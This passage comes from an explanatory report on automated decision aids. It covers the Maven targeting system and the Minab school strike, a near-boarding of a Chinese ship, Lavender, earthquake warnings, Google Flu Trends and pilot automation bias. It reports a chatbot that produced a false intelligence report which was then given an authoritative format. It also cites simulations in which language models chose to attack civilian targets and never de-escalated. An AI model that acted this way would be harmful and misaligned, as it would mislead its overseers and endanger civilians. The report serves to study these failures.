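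Errors also tend to become better known than successes. The two shootdowns are much better known than the nine engagements of real ballistic missiles, in which the crews rightly trusted the software. A crew with Petrov's scepticism might have spared the Tornado but let one of the nine missiles through. Petrov's reasoning would look reckless if the five missiles had been real. In none of the three cases did people dismiss a true warning, so anyone who learns from them alone will underestimate the danger of too much doubt.

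These cases are also limited as evidence about new threats, because none involved a new kind of attack. In each case, a person or system mistook sunlit cloud, an airliner, a returning jet or radio interference for an attack. An enemy with an unfamiliar weapon would more likely hope that the screen showed nothing worrying, which would leave the crew with no alarm to question.

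## What goes wrong when targeting and intelligence are sped up?

Air defence crews hurry because something may be flying towards them, but when the planners of an air campaign have too little time to check a target, the reason is usually a decision on their own side. The planners choose when the campaign starts and how many places it hits on the first day, and most of those places are buildings that will still be there a week later.

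Such a decision can make military sense. When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, American planners wanted to paralyse Iran's armed forces before they could respond. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of software called the Maven Smart System, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS. The United States also destroyed a primary school that day.

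### From raw data to an approved target

Maven is a decision aid that the software company Palantir builds for the US military. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017. All of the US combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations around the world, now use it. An official quoted in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. The command for the Middle East is Central Command, or Centcom.

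Maven first gathers data from sources that include drone video, satellite images and intercepted signals. Centcom's version drew on 179 sources in 2024. Before Maven, analysts had to use several disconnected systems, and sometimes carried printouts from one terminal to another. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, said that analysts spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

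Computer-vision models then search the images for objects such as vehicles and draw a yellow box around each one, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. This step matters most for targets that move or that nobody knew about. Fixed sites such as naval bases normally come from a list that people have compiled over many years (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). For these sites, Maven can start from the existing record without having to recognise anything.

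Language models summarise documents, look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. At the start of the Iran war, Maven's language model was Anthropic's Claude. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents.

Finally, Maven helps the staff rank targets by priority and proposes aircraft or missiles for each one, comparing the options by time to strike, distance and fuel. This resembles the weapon-target assignment problem, except that the targets are on the ground and the user is the attacker. Once people have approved a strike, the user can order it and watch the result on the same screen. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, said in a statement quoted by DefenseScoop that humans will always make the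 final decisions on what to shoot.

CSIS cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 soldiers with Maven matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. CSIS also argues that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour. This is possible in principle, because analysts who no longer spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data could spend much longer thinking about each target. But a commander could instead use the saved time to approve more targets, and then each target would get no more thought than before.

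### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school stood in Minab, southern Iran, on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. In satellite images from 2013, the school and the base share one compound. By 2016, a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and markings for children's games. A Reuters investigation, carried by The Business Standard as *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, found that the school had a website and had been visible online for years.

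American targeting records still listed the building as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The authoritative records are in MIDB, a database from the 1980s that often relies on people to enter updates by hand. It lists both targets and places that the military must not strike. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and wrote a remark in a different tool, which was not connected to MIDB, so the remark never reached commanders. Reviewers looked at the building several more times over the following years without updating the record, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026).

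Much of what is publicly known about the next steps comes from officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry, who spoke anonymously to the Los Angeles Times for *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). In the last days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming attack, which left little time to settle the targets. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with other potential targets, and it emerged as one of the recommended targets for the first day. Preparing such lists had taken hours in past conflicts, but with Maven much of the work took several minutes.

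The target then went through the usual human review, which can involve intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. Confidence that the site was military stayed high throughout, according to The New Indian Express. Somebody had interpreted the site as military years earlier, and the later reviewers worked from that interpretation. A lawyer who reads that a building is a naval headquarters can correctly advise that naval headquarters are lawful targets, and a weapons specialist can choose the right missile, without either of them asking whether the building is still a headquarters.

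The military's databases carried warnings that some of the intelligence on Iranian targets was badly out of date. In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen (2026) reports that senior commanders bypassed these warnings and approved strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency".

Commanders can also order target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target, including any new imagery. One former senior intelligence official called it "unthinkable" to skip this check for the opening day of a war. Centcom did vet targets before the attack on Iran, but The Decoder says it is unclear whether it used the optional check.

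Centcom also had a team that specialised in preventing civilian harm, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts had reduced it from ten people to one. Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site, and it is uncertain whether a review would have caught the error.

On the morning of 28 February the school was sending its pupils home because the war had started. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit it before many parents could arrive. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, quotes a teacher who said the first missile hit at about 11:16 and the second less than a minute later. According to a Red Crescent doctor, staff moved a group of pupils to the prayer room after the first explosion, and the second missile hit that area too.

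Reports of the death toll differ. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths. Cohen cites Iranian state media's figure of 168 children and 14 adults, whereas Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, cites UN and Iranian officials for a total of at least 168. In April, the prosecutor of Minab County lowered the total from 168 to 156, including 120 pupils and an unborn child. Some outlets therefore seem to have mistaken the early total for the number of children. Amnesty International also reports 156 dead, 120 of them children. Airwars has since identified at least 157 victims by name, including 123 children. Its count is the best supported because it rests on named individuals and other researchers can check it.

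The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, and The Yeshiva World's *CENTCOM Chief* reports that he called the inquiry complex because the school sat on an active cruise missile site. In September, UN investigators concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime.

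### One target every 86 seconds

Attacking 1,000 targets in 24 hours means one every 86 seconds. If ten teams had divided the work, each would have had about 14 minutes per target. That is probably enough time to look up a place online and compare two satellite images, but not to order a new image or settle a disagreement between analysts.

However, these figures describe the rate of the strikes, and nobody had to find and approve each target in 86 seconds. Albergotti reports that the United States had compiled its target list over decades, and people would have reviewed the targets again in the last day or two before the attack. The New Indian Express reports that assessing and approving more than 1,000 potential targets took days. If ten teams had divided the targets and worked around the clock for three days, each team would have had about 43 minutes per target. The real number of teams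 and hours is not public.

Preparing targets early gives people more time to choose them, but the targets may change before an attack. In Minab, the limit that mattered was how quickly people could update old records. Beginning in 2017, when relations with North Korea deteriorated, American intelligence staff tried to update several thousand old records of targets there. They had satellites take new images, and the critical updates took more than a year. If "several thousand" means 3,000 and the work took exactly a year, they updated about eight targets a day. At that rate, 1,000 targets would take about four months.

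The staff preparing for Iran had less than four months. Analysts could not update all of the information before the strikes began, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Maven had made it much faster to assemble and rank a list of targets, but someone still had to check whether each entry was accurate.

Claims about how much Maven increased the pace also need care. CSIS calls 1,000 targets in a day a tenfold increase over what was possible before. But *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026) quotes Cooper as calling the campaign nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, long before Maven existed. The two comparisons may measure different things, and the tenfold figure is easier to believe if it refers to how many targets a staff of a given size can process.

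### Old records or too much haste

People who know the American targeting system disagree about what went wrong. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame the people who analyse satellite photographs and maintain the target lists. They think artificial intelligence would probably not have made this mistake, because software can compare images and search public information for thousands of sites. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Defense One (2026) puts more weight on speed, arguing that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can check the steps.

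People reviewed the building several times in the years after 2019, when they were not preparing the opening day of a war, and still did not correct its entry. This is the best evidence for blaming the records, and it means that more time would not necessarily have saved the school.

Haste better explains why the building stayed on the list in February. If Cohen's sources are right, commanders knew that some of their records were badly out of date and went ahead because they were in a hurry. A smaller attack might have left out the Minab building or allowed enough time to check it again. The size and timing of the attack were political and military choices, but Maven made it easier to choose a large one at short notice.

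Misplaced trust in Maven may also have contributed. The inquiry's officials said that some Centcom staff relied too heavily on it and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this, since Palantir added a feature for re-examining the intelligence behind a target only after the strike. If reviewers took the absence of a warning as evidence that the record was sound, this was a different form of automation bias from that of the Patriot crews of 2003, who believed a false alarm.

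The available reporting does not show that any software decided by itself to attack a school.

An Air Force general from outside Centcom led the inquiry and submitted findings in April, but the Pentagon had not published them by late September. Defense Intelligence Agency analysts would normally have carried out a broader review of such a strike, but commanders had not ordered one by early July. One US official told Cohen that the internal inquiry was meant to replace it.

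Several facts that would help apportion blame are therefore not public. Outsiders do not know how long anyone spent on the Minab entry, what Maven showed the reviewers, or whether any of them opened a recent image of the site. They also do not know whether everyone who approved the target could see the warning about old intelligence, or only a few senior officers. The officials who have spoken are anonymous, and some may want to shift the blame.

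### What Centcom changed

By late September, Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to the Maven software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises reporting by Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. Centcom has also added more publicly available information about civilian activity and tightened the procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before a strike. The new features had already caught some anomalies, a person familiar with them told Bloomberg.

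These changes would probably have helped in Minab, since an automated search can find a school that has a website. They would do less to protect a clinic that has no website and looks like a warehouse from above. If Maven found no sign of civilian use, reviewers could even become more confident about striking such a building.

Maven also cannot correct the authoritative database. An analyst who learns from Maven that a record is wrong still has to get somebody to change it, or the same error can reappear in the next plan.

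More warnings are useful only if commanders act on them. If the new checks flag 200 of 1,000 targets the night before an attack, for example, someone has to postpone the attack, drop the 200 targets or approve them without reviewing them properly. Commanders reportedly faced a similar choice in February and approved the targets.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed this in September in a CNN article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing people familiar with the incident.

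US Special Operations Command Pacific supplied intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest, and an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

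The military began preparing to intercept the ship. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely. They discovered that the analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo, and the boarding did not go ahead.

One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", though boarding the ship might have led only to a diplomatic row. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* notes that CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used. We therefore cannot say whether a better model would have got the answer right.

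The second use of artificial intelligence made the finding more believable without making it more accurate. Officers who receive a standard intelligence report do not repeat the analyst's work. They take the format as a sign that a trained person weighed the sources and matched the wording to the strength of the evidence. That assumption used to be reasonable because such a report was hard to write without doing much of that work, but a language model can produce the headings and measured tone without doing it.

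Suppose a commander will order a boarding only if the evidence seems at least 90 per cent reliable. From experience, the commander considers standard reports about 95 per cent reliable, and would consider an unchecked chatbot answer 70 per cent reliable. The commander asks for more evidence if an analyst forwards the chatbot's answer as it is, but sends the boarding party if the analyst forwards the same answer as a standard report.

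The chatbot's use of secret intelligence probably also made the report more convincing. Some of the details may have been accurate, and a reader who recognised them would have had more reason to believe the conclusion.

A simple remedy is to require analysts to mark which findings came from a language model and who checked them. According to experts cited in Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*, the American government has no common standard for verifying such information, and agencies use different tools under different rules. With marking, the first reader would have known to ask about the finding before any aircraft took off, though marking would not have corrected the analyst's mistake.

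### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also tested how language models behave when they make the decisions in a simulated crisis. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulations with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, and all three models chose to attack civilian targets. Llama did so an average of 3.47 times per simulation and Gemini 0.90 times. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose to give way or withdraw. Deadlines changed the results. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline but won 75 per cent of those with one, while Claude won every game without a deadline but only 33 per cent of those with one. A model that seems cautious in an unhurried test may therefore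 behave differently when time is short. These experiments are much weaker evidence of how often a military system would give bad advice. Each of Payne's games produced a winner, which may have discouraged the models from backing down, and Drinkall warns that results for public models do not predict the behaviour of systems adapted for military use.

### Lavender

Before the Iran war, the best-known dispute about fast targeting concerned Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine*, from interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. If that rate applied to the whole list,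 about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The Israeli military denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

The two descriptions of the software differ less than they seem to, because a database that cross-references sources can still produce a list of names. The important disagreement is about the human check. A reviewer can confirm in twenty seconds that a name belongs to a man, but that is not enough time to work out whether he is a militant.

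### Maven and civilian deaths in Somalia

The Minab strike alone cannot show whether Maven makes civilian deaths more or less common overall. Journalist Namir Shabibi tried to answer that question with older data from Somalia, where American special forces received Maven's image-recognition software in December 2017. Airwars published the investigation, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), with The Intercept in November.

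Shabibi describes a 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, during which Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the arm of a third. The survivor said that they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his account. Finding the vehicle sooner did not help establish who was in it. If the survivor was telling the truth, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but the people inside were misidentified.

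Shabibi compares civilian harm in Somalia before and after Maven came into use. She finds that harm increased afterward, and that there is no evidence for the claim that the software made strikes more accurate or less harmful. The number of strikes that used Maven is still secret, so she cannot separate the strikes that used it from those that did not.

The increase does not show that Maven caused the additional deaths, because other things changed at about the same time. In March 2017, nine months before the software arrived, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities. This removed strict Obama-era limits on strikes (The Intercept, 2020). The looser rules alone could have increased civilian deaths.

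The United States also attacked far more often. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* reports Airwars figures of 276 strikes and ground operations in Trump's first term, compared with 67 under the two previous presidents. Alleged civilian deaths rose from 59–157 to 134–174. Alleged deaths per operation, however, fell from at least 0.9 to about 0.5 or 0.6, so the choice of measure can easily change the conclusion. The fall is not evidence that Maven saved lives, because Trump's term began almost a year before the software arrived and the later attacks may have been of a different kind.

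Even the number of civilian deaths is disputed. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that American operations in Somalia have killed between 91 and 167 civilians since 2007, counting only the better-supported reports, while the US military has confirmed five. The official figure is too small to show whether such deaths have become more or less common.

Shabibi's more modest finding, that there is no evidence of a benefit, is therefore much better supported than the headline about rising deaths. A proper test would compare similar strikes made with and without Maven in the same months, and only the Pentagon has the records to do that.

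## Do the same failures occur in civil emergencies?

Decision aids for natural disasters fail in much the same ways as those used in war, even though no enemy is trying to trick them. This suggests that enemy deception is not the main cause of the failures in war. In 2011 Japan's warning system repeatedly announced large earthquakes that had not happened, and in 2009 Google Flu Trends missed the start of a pandemic.

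### How Japan computes an earthquake warning

An earthquake sends out fast P-waves, which do little damage, and slower S-waves, which bring the strong shaking. Seismometers near the source detect the P-waves, and software has to predict the shaking before the S-waves reach towns further away. The Japan Meteorological Agency has run a public warning service since October 2007. The seven warnings it issued from January to July 2025 took between 4.8 and 22.3 seconds, according to its annual record, *令和７年（2025年）の緊急地震速報の提供状況* (2025).

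*Developments of the Nationwide Earthquake Early Warning System in Japan* (Kodera, Hayashimoto and colleagues, 2021) describes the system's original method. The software estimates where the earthquake began, mainly from when the P-waves reached different stations, and its magnitude from how far the ground moved. An equation then uses the magnitude and distance to predict the shaking in each area on Japan's intensity scale, which runs from 0 to 7 and splits 5 and 6 into lower and upper halves. If the prediction for any area is 5-lower or higher, the level at which severe damage becomes likely, the system issues a warning without human approval.

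The agency scores these predictions by the percentage of areas where the predicted intensity was within one level of the actual intensity, counting only areas where at least one of the two was 4 or higher. Until March 2010 the score was about 80 per cent.

### Two earthquakes read as one

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off north-eastern Japan. The warning system alerted the nearest region before the strong shaking arrived, but predicted too little shaking around Tokyo because it treated the earthquake as if it came from a single point, when a very long fault had broken. It then missed several large aftershocks whose first waves were hidden by the shaking from earlier ones.

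The false warnings came from aftershocks that happened almost simultaneously in different places. The software took them for one earthquake, and this produced huge overestimates because of the way it calculates magnitude. A simple formula that Japanese seismologists have long used is

$$M = \log_{10} A + 1.73 \log_{10} \Delta - 0.83$$

where $A$ is the ground movement in micrometres and $\Delta$ is the distance to the earthquake in kilometres. (The warning system uses a more elaborate version.) The same movement implies a bigger earthquake if the source is further away. Suppose a station is 20 kilometres from a magnitude 4.5 earthquake, but the software attributes the movement to another earthquake 400 kilometres away. The distance is 20 times too large, which adds 1.73 × log₁₀ 20, or about 2.25, to the magnitude. The software then reports a magnitude of about 6.7.

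On 12 April 2011, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake off Chiba coincided with a magnitude 2.8 earthquake in Fukushima that nobody felt. The software treated the two as a single large earthquake in Fukushima and warned a wide area. It predicted shaking of intensity 7, the top of the scale, but the strongest shaking anywhere was 5-lower.

The designers had reasonably assumed that waves detected by several stations within seconds of each other came from one earthquake. This is normally true, and treating one earthquake as two could weaken the warning. The original software therefore grouped observations generously, using only their arrival times, and could not move an observation to a different earthquake until it had finished processing the first. After the main shock, the assumption was wrong more often. The system had issued 17 warnings in its first 41 months. Liu and Yamada, in *Bayesian Approach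 for Identification of Multiple Events in an Early Warning System*, count 70 in the month after the main shock, of which 63 per cent overestimated the shaking by at least two levels. The agency's score for the year to March 2011 fell to 28 per cent.

### Twelve years of repairs

The first repairs came quickly but solved only part of the problem. The Japan Meteorological Agency's notice *緊急地震速報の改善について* (August 2011) reviewed 38 faulty warnings issued since mid-March and found that in 28 of them the software had treated two earthquakes as one. Many of these cases involved a small earthquake, so the agency made the software ignore any that were too small to need a warning. When the agency tested this change on the 28 cases, it improved 13 of them. The agency told the public to expect further mistakes, but to take cover anyway because some earthquake would be under way.

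The software made more mistakes in April 2016, during a series of earthquakes around Kumamoto in southern Japan. It combined two small earthquakes into one of magnitude 6.9 and again predicted intensity 7, although the strongest shaking was only intensity 3. The Japan Meteorological Agency's *同時に複数の地震が発生した場合の緊急地震速報の技術的な改善について* (2016) uses this case to introduce a new method, the integrated particle filter, which went into operation that December.

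A particle filter keeps many candidate explanations of the data, each with its own location and magnitude, and favours those that fit best. The new method also uses the strength of the waves as well as their timing, and includes stations that have detected nothing. A large earthquake in Fukushima should shake the stations there hard, so if they have barely moved, that is evidence against that explanation.

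Kodera and colleagues, who work for the agency, report that the score rose from 69.7 per cent in the eight months before the change to 83.6 per cent in the fifteen months after it. The two periods had different earthquakes, so the change may not account for all of the rise. Simulations with the 2011 and 2016 earthquakes are better evidence of improvement, and they also showed far fewer excessive warnings.

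In March 2018 the agency added a method called PLUM, which doesn't try to identify the earthquake at all. It assumes that shaking observed within 30 kilometres of a place will soon arrive there at the same strength, after a correction for the ground. The predicted intensity at place $k$ is

$$I_k = \max_i (I_i - F_i) + F_k$$

where $I_i$ is the intensity at a nearby station $i$, and $F$ is the amount by which the local ground amplifies shaking. Suppose one station records 4.0 on soft ground that adds 0.5, and another records 3.8 on firm ground that adds nothing. The larger corrected value is 3.8. If the ground at $k$ adds 0.7, the prediction is 4.5, which is just enough for a warning.

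PLUM can't treat two earthquakes as one, because it doesn't estimate how many there are. However, it gives less warning, since strong shaking must already have reached somewhere nearby, and it tends to overpredict shaking close to shallow inland earthquakes. The system now calculates both kinds of prediction and uses the higher one for each area. From March 2018 to the end of 2020, PLUM's worst overprediction was three levels, compared with six for the methods that locate an earthquake first.

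The old mistake recurred in a different part of the software. On 5 January 2018 two minor earthquakes occurred three seconds and about 400 kilometres apart. The particle filter located both correctly, but the agency was still running older methods alongside it, and a later step, which decided whether the methods had found the same earthquake, treated the two as one. According to *How to improve earthquake early warning for multiple simultaneous earthquakes*, the system estimated a magnitude of 6.4 from shaking at a station near one earthquake and the location of the other. In July 2020 one of the older methods placed an earthquake 440 kilometres too far north, and the system warned people who felt nothing. The agency responded with a rule that the magnitude estimate could not use stations more than 700 kilometres away.

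In September 2023 the Japan Meteorological Agency removed the faulty step by processing all the data with one improved particle filter. Its *緊急地震速報の技術的改善(令和５年)* (2023) reports that the new version separates the two earthquakes of January 2018.

The system again merged two earthquakes on 1 January 2024, when a magnitude 7.6 earthquake struck the Noto peninsula 13 seconds after a magnitude 5.9 in almost the same place. This time the confusion did little harm, and the smaller earthquake triggered a warning that gave people extra time. Experts disagree about why the warnings then spread to more distant areas. Noguchi, writing for the agency in *2023年に発表した緊急地震速報と令和６年能登半島地震における発表状況*, says that the system extended them as its magnitude estimate grew. A conference abstract, *2024年能登半島地震の震源過程と緊急地震速報に与えた影響*, says that the estimate stuck at 6.6 for about 30 seconds and that the later warnings must have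 come from PLUM, the method that does not interpret the earthquake.

### False alerts from faulty instruments

On 4 December 2025 ShakeAlert, the American earthquake warning system, sent phones an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, but no such earthquake had occurred. *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), from the US Geological Survey, traces the alert to false readings from five seismometers. A communications fault between Reno and the processing centres caused three of the readings, a broken seismometer caused one, and ordinary city noise caused the other.

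Agreement among five stations is strong evidence only if they can't all be wrong for the same reason. Here a single fault accounted for three of the five. The software's safeguards against such signals were insufficient, and the Survey plans to change how it handles false triggers.

Japan had a comparable case in August 2013, when noise from a seabed sensor triggered an earthquake warning for areas from the Tokyo region to Kyushu, but nobody felt any shaking. The Japan Meteorological Agency replaced the faulty part and changed the software so that it would not count similar noise as an earthquake, according to the agency's committee report, *「緊急地震速報評価・改善検討会」技術部会（第５回）報告* (2014).

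### Google Flu Trends

Google launched Flu Trends in November 2008 to estimate flu levels from people's searches. Its estimates took about a day, whereas the official American figures appear one to two weeks late. The official figures come from clinics that report what share of their patients have a flu-like illness.

To build the system, Google compared the weekly counts of 50 million common searches with the official figures for 2003 to 2007, and kept the 45 searches that matched best. It then fitted a simple model:

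$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log\frac{Q}{1-Q}$$

Here $P$ is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, $Q$ is the share of all searches that are on the list, and the two $\beta$ values are constants fitted to past data. The model relies on people searching the same way whenever there is the same amount of flu.

Many of the searches Google Flu Trends used were only loosely connected with flu. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) reports that searches for complications such as pneumonia (often misspelt) made up 42 per cent of the search volume, while searches containing the word "flu" made up 2 per cent. The model worked while every outbreak was a normal winter one. When the new H1N1 virus arrived in the spring of 2009, people searched much less for bronchitis and pneumonia than the model assumed for that level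 of illness.

Google's flu estimates barely rose. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared the amount of illness above the normal seasonal level with Google's estimate of it. Nationally, Google's model detected 3 per cent of this extra illness. In New York City, flu-like illness peaked at 14.3 per cent of emergency visits, while Google's estimate for the state peaked at 1.4 per cent.

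Google rebuilt the model that September, using data from the pandemic's first months and about 160 searches. Most of the search volume was now for flu symptoms. The new model did reasonably well that autumn and detected 74 per cent of the extra illness nationally. But in the winter of 2012–13 it estimated 2.68 times as much extra illness as clinics reported, and almost three times as much in New York City.

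Heavy news coverage of flu that winter may have led healthy people to search for it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Google had also changed its search engine to suggest related searches and possible diagnoses, which probably increased some of the searches the model counted.

The errors were easy to overlook because people judged the model by correlation, which measures whether two series rise and fall together, regardless of their size. If the true figures are 2, 4 and 6 and the estimates are 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, the correlation is perfect. Cook and colleagues, who worked for Google and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, concluded that both models had performed well during the pandemic, although they acknowledged that the first had failed in the early months. Olson and colleagues found that the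 correlation was often very high even when the estimates were badly wrong, including in 2012–13.

*Social media*, an article on outbreak surveillance, reports that Google stopped publishing its Flu Trends estimates in 2015. The clinic reports that Flu Trends was supposed to anticipate continued after that. Even three-week-old clinic reports gave a better estimate of current flu than Google's model, though combining the two worked better than using either alone. New York already had a good alternative, a daily count of emergency-department visits, which Olson and colleagues found to be as timely as Google's estimates and more accurate. Health officials could also look up the ages and locations of the patients behind an odd signal, whereas Google's model used only searches, and a search for "fever" might come from a parent in another state.

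### Where to station ambulances

Evolutionary algorithms can also plan evacuations, relief deliveries and ambulance cover, but a plan that is best on average can fail in a flood. In an invented example, a river divides a town that has two ambulances, and 60 per cent of calls come from the west bank and 40 per cent from the east. The algorithm breeds plans as it did for the interceptors, with average response time as the objective function.

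If both ambulances wait on the west bank beside the bridge, they reach any caller in 6 minutes. If one waits in the middle of each bank, the nearer ambulance takes 4 minutes, but a quarter of the time it is already out and the other has to come, which takes 14 minutes. The average with one on each bank is therefore 6.5 minutes, so the optimiser puts both beside the bridge.

Then a flood closes the bridge, and crossing the river means a 40-minute detour. Under the chosen plan, every caller on the east bank waits 40 minutes, and the town's average wait is 19.6 minutes. With one ambulance on each bank, the average would have been 13 minutes.

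Including floods in the objective function, using the town's own records, would change the optimiser's choice only if the bridge were closed on more than 7 per cent of days. If it closes on one day in a hundred, the averages become about 6.1 and 6.6 minutes, and the optimiser still chooses the bridge. A dispatcher who sees the river rising can do much better by sending one ambulance across while the bridge is open. Software could do this too, if its designers gave it the river level and let it change the plan during the day.

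### Why civil systems are easier to repair

Designers of civil systems see many more failures than designers of military systems do. The Japan Meteorological Agency (2023) counts 258 public warnings and 16,158 lower-level forecasts from October 2007 to January 2023, or about one warning every three weeks and nearly three forecasts a day. American Patriot crews had 11 engagements in the whole 2003 war.

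People who run civil systems also find out quickly whether they were right. Seismometers record the real shaking within minutes, and clinics report the real level of flu within a week or two. After an air strike on a vehicle, the attackers may never learn who was inside. Engineers can replay an old earthquake through new software and expect the next one to obey the same physics. An army can also replay its radar recordings, but an enemy who learns that the software has been fixed can change the attack, as the programs that attacked KataGo did.

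A mistaken warning usually does less harm than a mistaken strike. People may duck under a table before anyone can cancel a false earthquake warning, but doing so is safe. It is therefore reasonable to issue such warnings automatically on weak evidence, but not to fire weapons that way, even if both systems have the same error rate. False warnings still do harm if people start to ignore them, and failing to warn people of a real earthquake can kill them.

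The advantage is smaller for the rarest events, which often matter most. The 2009 pandemic was the first in more than forty years, so Google had only one example to learn from, and its rebuilt model later failed in the opposite direction. Civil systems aren't always open to inspection either. The Japanese agency published its false warnings and their causes, but Google never disclosed its full list of searches, so outsiders could only guess at what had gone wrong.

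The time available largely determined whether the remedy was a better algorithm or a person. Nobody can review an earthquake warning in five seconds, so Japan's engineers interpreted the warnings afterwards and built what they learned into the software. Flu spreads over weeks, which gives an epidemiologist time to call a hospital. Most military decisions about buildings also leave time for a person to check, unless a commander chooses to hurry them. A missile attack allows about as little time as an earthquake, but there are no thousands of earlier forecasts to learn from.

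## Do people notice when the machine is wrong?

Giving people time to check a recommendation helps only if they can tell a bad one from a good one. In studies of airline pilots, air traffic controllers and members of the public, all three groups did worse when the aid was wrong. Blind obedience explains less of this than one might expect, and people also reject good advice.

### A bad route past the thunderstorms

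In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave 30 airline pilots a program for changing an aircraft's route in flight. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Ten drew routes on a map themselves, and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival times and best altitudes. Another ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route within chosen limits on turbulence and rain. For the last ten, the computer displayed a suggested route as soon as it detected a problem with the original one.

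The program was brittle because it treated weather forecasts as certain, and the researchers chose one of their four test cases to expose this. In that case, an aircraft had just left Cheyenne for San Antonio, with thunderstorms scattered across its path. The computer automatically suggested a route to the east, between two severe storms that could grow and merge, although a route to the west was better.

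One of the ten pilots who drew their own routes chose the eastern one, compared with three of the ten who could ask for a suggestion and four of the ten who got one automatically. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues describe this as one design causing four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. The ratio is correct, but it compares four pilots with one. If the design made no difference and five of the twenty pilots in these two groups were going to choose the eastern route anyway, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 30 per cent of the time.

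Another case gives stronger evidence that the design mattered. All 30 pilots went north around a line of storms near the start of a flight from Portland. Of the 20 who could get suggestions from the computer, 18 took its route, which passed close to the storms. Only two of the ten who drew their own routes chose the same route, and six went farther around the storms. Chance would rarely produce so large a difference. Both routes were acceptable, so nobody made a mistake, but the computer clearly changed what the pilots did.

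*Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith et al., 1997) reports results from these pilots and from 27 dispatchers, the airline staff who plan flights from the ground. It concludes that a recommendation that appears early in people's own thinking can affect how they assess the situation, as well as which plan they choose.

### Why early advice matters

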